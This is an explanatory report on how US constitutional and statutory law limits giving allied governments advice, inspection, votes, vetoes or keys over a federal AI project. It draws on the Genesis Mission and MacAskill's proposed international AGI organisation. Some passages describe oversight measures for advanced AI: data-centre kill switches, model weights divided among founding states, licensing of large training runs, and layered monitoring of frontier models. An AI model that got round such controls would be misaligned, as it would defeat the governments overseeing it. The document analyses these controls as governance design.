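# US constitutional and statutory limits on sharing control of a federal AI project with foreign governments

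## What would shared control of a federal AI project mean, and which laws decide it?

Shared control of a federal AI project means that the United States lets other governments take part in running a programme to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The programme is federal if the US government owns, funds or directs it, whether an agency, a government corporation or a private contractor does the work. An allied government here is any foreign government that takes part by agreement with the United States. Its role could range from a right to comment on plans to a share of ownership. US officials can grant some of these rights under powers they already have, while others need an act of Congress. A few may run into constitutional limits that neither a statute nor a treaty can lift.

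### Federal AI programmes in late 2026

The closest thing to a federal AI project is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research. President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 through Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), and likened it to the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy is responsible for carrying it out, while the President's assistant for science and technology provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The Secretary's main task is to build a computing platform that connects the department's supercomputers to federal scientific datasets. Researchers are to use the platform to train foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many tasks) and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work.

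*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, July 2026) describes contributions from several federal agencies. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). The first-year portfolio came to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

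Foreign governments have a small role in the Mission. Trump's order directs the science assistant to "identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration", but only "to the extent appropriate". Any collaborator from outside the federal government must comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules and pass vetting before using the platform. Japan has become the Mission's first international partner under an agreement between the Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries, which the department announced in *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Partner status does not by itself give a country any power to make decisions. The order puts American officials in charge of the Mission, and under its closing clause it gives no outside party, including an ally, any right enforceable in court against the United States.

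The other recent federal initiatives are not development programmes. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The same day, Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control over frontier models (the most capable models of their time): internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord, which no foreign government signed, is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it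 morally binding.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members are US officials and advisers, and it answers to the President and the White House chief of staff. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies; the list does not include foreign governments. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump did not say at the launch what powers the group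 would have.

No existing programme gives a foreign government a formal say over American AI development, so anyone who wants to create such a programme has to start from general law.

### Forms of sharing

Proposals for joint projects combine several kinds of right, which run roughly from weak to strong.

| Form of sharing | What the allied government receives | Law that matters most |
|---|---|---|
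| Advice | A chance to comment before the United States decides | Statutes on outside advice to agencies |
| Access to information | Reports, test results or technical documents | Secrecy and export-control law |
| Inspection | Entry to sites or systems, to check facts for itself | Secrecy and export-control law |
| Board seat | A place and a voice in the governing body | The Appointments Clause |
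| Vote | A counted share in decisions, which other members can outvote | The Appointments Clause and limits on delegation |
| Veto | A rule that the project may not take a given step without the ally's consent | Limits on delegation |
| Key | A device or secret that can stop a data centre, or without which a model cannot run | Export-control law and limits on delegation |
| Equity | A share of ownership, with a claim on profits and perhaps votes | Congress's power over money and federal property |

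The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, prescribes how officers of the United States are appointed. An officer is a person in a continuing position who exercises significant federal authority, so the clause becomes relevant once a foreign representative does more than take part in discussions. Delegation is a transfer of governmental decision-making power by Congress. When an agency passes its own power to someone else, this is called subdelegation, and the legal question is whether Congress allowed it.

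The order of the table is only approximate. A veto can stop the project but not direct it, whereas a bloc of allies with enough votes could make it take a step that the US government opposes. Equity can be the strongest right or nearly the weakest, since some shares carry no vote. A veto is a rule that protects an ally only while American officials obey it, but a key works even if they stop obeying. That is why advocates want a key, and also why it may be harder to justify under US law than a written promise.

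### Two designs for a joint project

The most concrete design comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill proposes a new intergovernmental organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites.

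Nine countries would found the organisation. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because they are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Each member would have votes in proportion to its equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would get votes.

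Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include which values and limits developers train into the AI, whether to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a usable copy run it). MacAskill's appended draft treaty also requires two-thirds of the votes but drops the founding-member requirement, which affects how much power the allies would have to block major decisions.

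MacAskill then adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill says these measures guard against the United States, which might otherwise seize full control of the data centres once AGI existed. The draft treaty provides for neither the kill switches nor the divided weights, so both would need another legal basis.

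Members would also ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty's licensing rule, no member may train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, unless the organisation approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop the project's models, which it would own.

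MacAskill calls the note work in progress, expects many of its specifics to be wrong, and does not examine US law. The design is still useful here because it contains nearly every form of sharing in the table. It also raises a question of classification. The project fits the definition of a federal AI project because the US government would pay for much of it and control most of its routine decisions, but an international organisation would own the models. Giving work to such an organisation is legally different from seating foreign officials inside a US agency, so a plan could be unlawful in one form and lawful in the other.

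Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a second, more gradual design, a US-led allied public-private partnership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. Under its plan, the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out frontier training runs together at facilities with extensive security controls. They would first agree on a pilot project, then run it, increase their investment based on the results, bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join. The paper also proposes national regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to export chips only to countries that accept inspection.

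The two plans raise legal difficulties at different times. MacAskill's organisation needs votes, ownership and a training ban from the start. A pilot like Belfield's might begin as the kind of research agreement the Energy Department already makes. The harder questions would arise later, when the partners merged rival projects into the shared one.

### International obligations and domestic law

The Constitution overrides all other US law. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of American civilians overseas, four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from constitutional restraints. Lawyers now treat the point as settled. An ally's veto over the project would therefore be invalid if it violated the Constitution, even if every senator had voted for it.

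Federal statutes and treaties rank next. In American usage, a treaty is an international agreement approved by two-thirds of the senators voting. If a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, one that US courts apply without further legislation, the courts follow whichever is later. A congressional-executive agreement, which both houses authorise or approve by an ordinary act, gets its domestic legal force from that act. A sole executive agreement rests on the President's constitutional authority alone and, on the usual view, cannot override a statute. An executive order cannot override a statute either. Under the renaming order of September 2026, for example, agencies now write "super intelligence", but acts of Congress that refer to artificial intelligence keep their wording until Congress amends them.

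Governments also use non-binding arrangements, which are written political commitments that create no obligation under international law. They are quick to make, but an ally has no legal claim if the United States abandons one.

Even a binding international agreement may not change domestic law. The standard example is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals convicted in state courts without being told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally. But it held that the ruling was not enforceable domestic law and that the President could not make it so by memorandum, which left Texas free to execute José Medellín later that year.

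MacAskill's training ban would meet the same difficulty. The United States could promise its allies by treaty that nobody on its territory would train a model above the threshold without permission. If the treaty was not self-executing, an American company that did so anyway would put the United States in breach of the treaty without breaking any American law. The government would need a statute to stop the company. Congress can also pass a later statute that contradicts the treaty, and US courts will apply the statute even though the international obligation remains.

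### Presidential power under *Youngstown*

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) largely determines how far a President can go without Congress. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful by six votes to three. Congress had considered giving Presidents such a power five years earlier and declined. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done, and the Court has since adopted his scheme.

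The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. If Congress passed an act letting the Secretary of Energy admit Britain and Japan to a joint training programme and share its test results with them, a President who signed an agreement within the act's terms would have that authorisation. A challenger would have to show that the federal government as a whole lacked the power to make the agreement.

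Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, Jackson described a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends on circumstances. A presidential promise to consult allies before deploying a federally funded model might fall in this zone if no statute covered the subject. Long acquiescence by Congress strengthens the President's claim to authority. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court relied partly on such acquiescence when it upheld the suspension of American claims against Iran, which was part of the settlement that freed the US embassy hostages.

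Presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against the will of Congress. If a statute forbade the Energy Department to send model weights abroad and the President shipped encrypted fragments of them to eight allies anyway, the President could win only by showing that the Constitution gives the office a power over the matter that Congress cannot restrict. Such arguments rarely succeed, but in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court let the President disregard a statute on passports because it intruded on the President's exclusive power to recognise foreign states.

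Congress already regulates exports, secrets, federal spending and government property in detail. Much of what an ally might want from an AI project involves one of these subjects, so a President cannot assume that Congress has left the matter open.

### Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel

Courts have decided few cases about foreign participation in federal decisions, partly because it is hard to find a plaintiff injured by such an arrangement. Much of the guidance comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which carries out the Attorney General's duty to advise the President and the departments on the law. The executive branch treats OLC's formal opinions as binding on its agencies. Courts need not follow them, though judges sometimes find their reasoning persuasive, and Congress has never accepted them as final.

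A dispute over scientific cooperation with China shows the weight of OLC opinions. In 2011 Congress barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. OLC advised that September that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to certain diplomatic activities. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by hosting a Chinese delegation in May. No court resolved the disagreement, and OLC's view prevailed within the executive branch.

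In practice, officials could therefore put an allied veto into effect once an OLC opinion approved it, and those who relied on the opinion in good faith would have little reason to fear prosecution. The ally would have much less assurance that the veto would last. OLC can withdraw its opinions, as it did in 2004 with a 2002 memorandum on the interrogation of detainees, and a President or Attorney General can decline to follow its advice.

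## When is a treaty needed, and when will an executive agreement do?

A joint AI project would rarely need a treaty, but most of its important terms would need an act of Congress. The executive branch has long maintained that Congress can authorise by ordinary statute almost any agreement that two-thirds of the Senate could approve as a treaty. Some scholars disagree, and their argument is strongest against plans like MacAskill's, in which an international body would decide what American companies may do. A President can also make some binding agreements alone and offer allies political promises on many subjects, but neither can override a federal statute.

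### How the United States makes a treaty

*Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's manual, requires officials to get written authorisation from the Secretary of State or a designated officer before they negotiate a treaty or other significant agreement, or even hold exploratory talks. Permission to negotiate does not by itself include permission to sign.

After a treaty is signed, the President sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee normally examines it before the full Senate votes. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote. The Senate can attach reservations that change the treaty's legal effect. As the law professors McGinnis and Shane explain in *Article II, Section 2*, the President then decides whether to ratify the treaty on those terms.

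The House of Representatives does not vote on a treaty, but it votes on any statute that funds or implements it. A joint AI project would need both kinds of statute.

An approved treaty can authorise later agreements. In *Wilson v. Girard*, the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan. The Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements, knowing that this one was planned. An administration might likewise cite an existing defence treaty as authority for an AI project with Japan or the NATO allies. The argument would be weaker than in *Girard*, because the senators who approved those treaties decades ago had no such project in mind.

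### Agreements that rest on a statute

Congress can authorize a congressional-executive agreement before or after it is negotiated. For the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the President negotiated first, and Congress then passed an act to approve and implement the agreement. Such an act needs a majority in each house and the President's signature. But ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so in practice the agreement often needs 60 Senate votes, compared with 67 for a treaty. Congress can lower the threshold to a simple majority by enacting expedited procedures in advance.

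Congress can also authorise agreements before anyone negotiates them. The Congressional Research Service (2023) gives the example of the CLOUD Act, which permits data-sharing agreements only with countries that offer strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. Other laws use a "report-and-wait" system, under which the executive branch must submit an agreement to Congress some time before it takes effect. Under some of these laws, the agreement then takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. Since the President can veto that resolution, Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop the agreement. Nuclear cooperation agreements, which a later section discusses, follow a related procedure.

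A statute for a joint AI project could combine these methods. It could name the eligible allies, set the security standards they must meet, list the rights officials may grant them, and give Congress 60 days to examine each agreement.

Administrations sometimes rely on statutes that do not mention international agreements. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, treat implied authorisation by Congress as a legal basis separate from the claim that a President may make agreements consistent with existing domestic law. Both claims can provoke opposition. The Obama administration first defended the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the United States signed in 2011, as an exercise of the President's own power. After members of Congress objected, it argued that an earlier copyright-enforcement statute had implicitly approved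 the agreement, but many legal scholars rejected that argument too. General statutes on energy research might support an agreement to run joint experiments, but they would be poor authority for one that gave allies votes on whether to deploy a model.

### What a President can agree to alone

A sole executive agreement needs no vote in either house of Congress. The State Department manual bases the power to make one on four presidential roles: representing the nation abroad, recognising foreign governments, commanding the armed forces and seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

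Recent administrations have read these powers broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that the State Department has relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information, and an agreement establishing a US-Ukraine investment fund. These agreements are useful precedents for officials who want to set up an AI partnership quickly, but they are weaker evidence of what a court would accept, because the department gave little explanation of its authority and no court has ruled on it.

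The Supreme Court's decisions upholding sole executive agreements mostly concern the settlement of claims. When Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned to the United States its claims to Russian assets held in America. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Court let the federal government pursue money that a nationalised Russian company had deposited with a New York banker, regardless of New York's policy on confiscation. *United States v. Pink* (1942) applied the same principle to the New York assets of a Russian insurance company, overriding a state court ruling that favoured the company's foreign creditors.

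The Iran settlement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* moved American claims out of US courts and into an international tribunal. The Court upheld it but stressed that the decision was narrow and did not give the President a general power to settle claims. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further in one respect, by setting aside a state law that the executive agreements at issue did not expressly forbid. California had required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court held, five to four, that the law interfered with a federal policy of encouraging voluntary settlements, which the President had pursued through agreements with Germany and other countries.

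The Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) makes it risky to rely on a broad reading of *Garamendi*, under which a President might use an AI agreement to displace conflicting state laws. The Court described its claims-settlement cases as involving "a narrow set of circumstances" and emphasised the long history of Presidents settling such claims with Congress's knowledge. It found no comparable history of Presidents ordering state courts to reopen criminal judgments. Presidents have no long record of letting allies control domestic technology programmes either.

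Conflict with a federal statute is a more serious obstacle to an executive agreement. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement restricting imports of Canadian potatoes, because Congress had set a different procedure for limiting such imports. The Supreme Court affirmed on other grounds, but the usual view is still that a sole executive agreement cannot override an act of Congress. McGinnis and Shane find no case suggesting otherwise.

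Under these rules, a President could probably bind the United States to consult Britain before deploying a model that the Energy Department owns, because the promise would govern how executive officials use powers they already have. A President could not use such an agreement to make a private laboratory stop training a model, since that order would need some basis in domestic law.

### Political commitments

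A non-binding arrangement needs less authority still, but officials cannot make a binding agreement non-binding by calling it a memorandum of understanding. Under the State Department's rule, published in the Federal Register (2023), whether an agreement is binding depends mainly on what the parties intend. Precise undertakings suggest that they intend to be bound, while vague ones usually suggest that they do not. The department's examples of agreements that may be binding include those on substantial scientific or technical cooperation and on pooling data. If the parties intend no legal obligation, a document that specifies which test results the project will share, and when, should therefore state plainly that it creates none.

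The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department has relied solely on Article II for every non-binding instrument in the reports it published through October 2025. One precedent is *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), in which an appeals court accepted the executive branch's informal arrangements with foreign steel producers to limit their exports. But a non-binding instrument does not change existing legal authorities, according to the Service's *International Law and Agreements*. An official who promises to show allies a model's safety tests can keep that promise only if secrecy and export-control law already permit the disclosure.

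### The State Department's criteria

The department's procedure for choosing and approving an instrument takes its name from Circular 175, which it issued in 1955. Where the Constitution permits more than one instrument, officials consider eight factors:

- how far the agreement brings commitments or risks for the whole nation;
- whether the parties intend it to affect state laws;
- whether it can take effect without further legislation;
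- past US practice with similar agreements;
- what Congress prefers;
- how formal the agreement should be;
- how long it should last and how quickly the parties need it;
- general international practice.

The department does not assign weights to these factors. For MacAskill's project, the risks to the nation, the need for legislation and the possible duration all favour formal approval by the Senate or by Congress as a whole, but the need for speed favours an executive agreement.

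Past practice is mixed. The United States joined Intelsat, MacAskill's model, by signing the interim agreements as executive agreements in 1964, after Congress had passed the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. But Intelsat did not require its members to stop their citizens from developing a technology, and agreements that restrict weapons have more often gone to the Senate.

The procedure also requires officials to address funding early. Each request for authority goes to the Secretary or a delegate with a legal memorandum and must disclose any promise of funds, goods or services beyond the approved budget. The department will not authorise such a promise unless the President's budget covers it or the President has decided to seek the money. This check operates within the executive branch and does not oblige Congress to provide the money.

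### What Congress must be told

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because it feared that Presidents were making international commitments without its knowledge. In 2022 Congress extended the act to some non-binding arrangements, and the change took effect in September 2023. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the Secretary of State to report at least monthly to the leaders of both houses and the two committees on foreign affairs. Each report must contain the text of every agreement signed or concluded in the previous month and a detailed description of its legal basis.

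An agency must consult the Secretary of State before it concludes a binding agreement and must give the Secretary the text within 15 days of concluding it. The Secretary must publish most agreements within 120 days after they take effect. Classified agreements need not be published, but Congress still receives them, in a classified annex if necessary.

Side documents count as part of an agreement if the parties conclude them in conjunction with it. MacAskill's kill switches and divided model weights do not appear in the draft treaty. If the founders put those safeguards in a binding side letter concluded in conjunction with the treaty, the Secretary would have to send Congress that letter too.

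The duty applies to a non-binding arrangement if it could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee makes a written request for it. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements for detaining people in El Salvador whom the United States had removed. The State Department then included diplomatic notes on the subject in its next report.

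The reporting duty has a large exception for non-binding arrangements made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. If the Energy Department used its ordinary research powers to make a non-binding promise of an advisory role for Japan in an AI project, Congress would probably receive the text. The act might not require anyone to report the same promise if the Defense Department made it.

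The reporting system gives Congress time to object but does not require its approval. Under the State Department's rule in the Federal Register, an agency's failure to follow the reporting procedures does not affect the agreement's validity, so an ally would not lose its rights because an American official filed a report late.

### When courts can apply a treaty directly

*Medellín* also shows how closely judges may examine a treaty's wording when deciding whether it is self-executing. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decision of the International Court of Justice in any case to which it is a party. The Supreme Court read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. It also noted that the Charter's remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

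MacAskill's draft has similar wording. Member countries "agree" to train large models only with approval, and the draft has no provision for courts to enforce the rule against companies. Clearer language might make parts of a treaty self-executing, but lawyers generally think a treaty cannot create a federal crime or appropriate money by itself, so the project would need a statute for both.

The rule that a treaty cannot override the Constitution comes from *Reid v. Covert*, a case about an individual right. A court-martial in Britain, sitting without a jury, had convicted Clarice Covert, a civilian, of murdering her husband, an Air Force sergeant. Justice Hugo Black's opinion referred to constitutional restraints on every branch of government, and the State Department's manual does not confine the rule to individual rights, although McGinnis and Shane describe it in those terms. Officials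 should therefore assume that a treaty cannot exempt an AI project from the Appointments Clause.

A treaty has one advantage over a statute. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, suggests that the federal government can use a treaty to regulate subjects beyond Congress's ordinary powers. This advantage would matter little here, because Congress's existing powers over interstate and foreign commerce, national defence and federal property cover most of what a large AI project would do.

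### Are treaties and congressional-executive agreements interchangeable?

Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether Congress can approve by statute any international agreement that the Senate could approve as a treaty. McDougal and Lans gave the leading early defence of this power in *Treaties and Congressional-Executive or Presidential Agreements* (1945), written as the United States prepared to join the United Nations, a generation after the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. They argued that the Constitution provides for treaties without making them the only route, and that 150 years of practice supported the alternatives.

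McDougal and Lans also thought the statutory route more democratic, because a minority of one house could not block it. The framers had excluded the House partly because they thought it too large for secret negotiations and partly because they distrusted popular control. Both reasons were weak by 1945, when the President negotiated without the Senate's day-to-day help and voters elected senators directly. McDougal and Lans also pointed out that a proposal to replace the two-thirds rule with a majority of all senators lost narrowly, by six states to five. That vote can also support the other side, since it shows that the delegates considered a lower threshold and rejected it.

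Bruce Ackerman and David Golove reached a similar result by a different argument in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995). They accepted that the framers' system had favoured the Senate, but argued that the country changed the constitutional rule during the 1940s. Public opposition to the Senate's minority veto and pressure from the House and the President led senators to accept agreements approved by both houses. One result was the 1945 statute that took the United States into the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

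Laurence Tribe replied in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995) that political practice cannot amend the Constitution. If a President can always choose a simple majority of both houses instead, the Senate's two-thirds requirement for treaties protects nobody. In 1945 the House passed an amendment to replace the two-thirds rule, but the Senate never approved it, which supports Tribe's argument.

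The Constitution gives some support to a middle position. It forbids the states to make treaties but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The framers evidently thought that some international agreements were not treaties, but it is hard to say which ones. Tribe argued that a distinct group of agreements needed the Senate's approval. The Justice Department rejected that argument in 1994, when it defended using a statute to approve the trade agreements that created the World Trade Organization.

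The department went further in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996). The National Security Council's legal adviser had asked whether a statute could authorise changes to an existing treaty, including an arms control treaty. The office reasoned that Congress can already change a treaty's domestic effect by passing a later statute, and that the United States and the other countries can change its international effect by agreement. If Congress authorises the President to make that agreement, the President acts with the powers of both branches, and the Senate need not give separate consent.

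To support this reasoning, OLC cited the joint resolution by which Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, part of SALT I. It also cited statutes approving American participation in an early-warning system and a peacekeeping force in the Sinai. These precedents show that the statutory route extends beyond trade, but not that the Senate has accepted it for every military subject. According to a 1988 State Department memorandum that OLC cited, all but one of the significant arms control agreements of the preceding decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. The Senate resisted when President Jimmy Carter considered asking for ordinary legislation to approve SALT II.

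It is less clear whether Congress could insist on a treaty. In a June opinion in its *1996 Memoranda & Opinions*, the Office of Legal Counsel expressed "serious doubts" about a bill requiring the Senate's consent for certain changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But the objection rested on the President's powers to interpret treaties and recognise foreign states, so it may not apply to a new AI agreement. Congress has previously barred Presidents from joining particular agreements without either a treaty vote or a statute.

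Courts may never settle the general dispute over when a treaty is required. In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to NAFTA because it considered the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement a political question.

The objection most relevant to an AI project is narrower than Tribe's. In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, McGinnis (2009) accepts that the United States may give international bodies power over its citizens, but argues that it must do so by treaty. McGinnis reasons that voters have little control over such bodies, so a higher threshold for creating them gives some protection. On this view, the NAFTA panels that decided disputes over import duties may well have been unconstitutional, because Congress created them by statute.

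MacAskill's organisation would raise the same issue if its refusal to permit a training run automatically made the run illegal in the United States. Congress could reduce the risk by having the organisation vote on each application and then letting the Secretary of Commerce decide under US law whether to license the run. The United States might break its promise if the Secretary ignored the vote, but no foreign body would directly change an American company's legal rights. McGinnis thinks delegations that bind only internationally raise no serious question under domestic law.

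### Would a training ban limit American armaments?

Congress has restricted the President's choice of instrument for arms limits, a subject that could matter here. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), *Policy formulation*, no action under any act may oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner" unless the President uses the treaty power or Congress passes further affirmative legislation. OLC treats these two routes as alternatives, and the SALT I resolution is an example of such legislation.

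A promise that private companies would stop frontier training would probably fall outside the section, because the armed forces could still train their own models. MacAskill's draft would probably fall within the section, because its limit of 10^27 operations applies to member countries and makes no exception for their armed forces. The Defense Department would need the organisation's approval to train a larger model for cyber operations or to control autonomous weapons.

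One can argue that this still does not limit "armaments". A general-purpose model is not a weapon, the armed forces could use the project's models, and the limit applies to training rather than deployment. The United States might also be able to approve its own applications for training licences. The draft does not list these licences among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, so the US share of 52% could be enough.

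The better reading is that a ban on training AI models would trigger the section if it included military models. If advanced models become central to weapons and military planning, a limit on creating them is militarily significant even though it does not cap the number of missiles or soldiers. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a partial precedent, since it restricted nuclear tests rather than the number of weapons and the Senate approved it as a treaty. American control of the licensing vote would not remove the obligation, because the applicant would still have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

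Two gaps remain. The section refers to action under "this chapter or any other Act", so a President might claim that a sole executive agreement rests on the Constitution and therefore falls outside the section. Congress would very likely contest that claim. The section also applies only to steps that "obligate" the United States, which leaves room for political commitments. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel cuts in tactical nuclear weapons without making a treaty. A President could similarly announce that the Pentagon would pause its largest training runs while allies did the same.

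The section would add little work for a binding ban, since the project would need legislation to control private companies anyway. But the drafters should mention military training expressly, because a general AI funding act might not count as the further legislation the section requires.

### Five clauses from MacAskill's draft treaty

Forethought's published draft puts every promise in one treaty, but its clauses do not all need the same legal authority. The table lists the least demanding instrument that could make each of five clauses work, assuming, as the executive branch does, that statutes and treaties are largely interchangeable.

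| Clause | Least demanding instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members can buy frontier chips | Non-binding arrangement | Officials can promise to use their existing licensing powers in the allies' favour |
| Members will make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | Sole executive agreement | The President controls negotiations and can bind the United States to hold them |
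| Countries in good standing receive a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty | Sole executive agreement | The President can promise how executive agencies and the armed forces will behave |
| Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes | Congressional-executive agreement | Congress would have to authorise and fund a project that the United States could not fully control |
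| Members may not train models above 10^27 operations without approval | Congressional-executive agreement with a domestic licensing law | The rule must bind private companies and may limit American armaments |

Weaker instruments give allies less to rely on. A President can promise talks about a permanent organisation but cannot promise that Congress will accept the result. A sovereignty clause in a sole executive agreement cannot prevent Congress from authorising military action. The clause probably does not trigger section 2573, because it restricts how the United States may use its capabilities but not whether it may develop them.

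The voting clause has a good precedent in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where members' votes depend largely on their financial shares. Congress authorised American membership of both by statute. But those institutions mainly lend money to governments, whereas MacAskill's would control the development and release of a technology. The more its votes directly changed the rights of people in the United States, the more seriously Congress would have to take McGinnis's argument for a treaty.

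If the founders kept all five clauses in one binding document, the whole document would need the authority that its most demanding clause requires. They could instead split the project into several agreements. The President could then offer chip licences and begin talks immediately, while Congress considered the voting rules and the training ban. Until Congress acted, the allies would have access and promises of consultation, but no binding share in the project's major decisions.

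## What can allied governments be allowed to see, advise on and inspect?

The executive branch can let allied governments advise on a federal AI project and inspect federal laboratories without a new act of Congress, as long as secrecy and export-control laws permit what the visitors see. The Defense Department can also host allied staff in its offices. A private company may invite allied inspectors in, but the government cannot force it to admit them unless Congress creates a procedure that satisfies the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches.

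### An allied advisory board

Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan set up a standing board to review the project's plans and send comments to the Secretary of Energy. The allied members would not need appointment under the Appointments Clause because, although their positions would be continuing, they would lack the federal authority that makes someone an officer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) describes that authority mainly as legal power to bind the government or other people for the public benefit, which members who can only give advice do not have.

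The board's influence makes little difference to this analysis. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that a President could give advisers substantial practical authority to develop and coordinate policy across agencies, as long as they received no legal power over any agency. The Secretary could follow the allied board's advice every time, provided the Secretary remained free to reject it.

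However, a body that is called advisory can still exercise powers reserved for officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that only officers could exercise many of the Federal Election Commission's powers, including issuing "advisory opinions", which gave private parties a legal defence. If Congress protected companies from liability whenever an allied board declared a model safe, the board would be changing legal rights, and its members would probably have to be officers. A rule that the project must wait 30 days for the board's comments looks legally safer, because the Secretary could then go ahead whatever the board thought.

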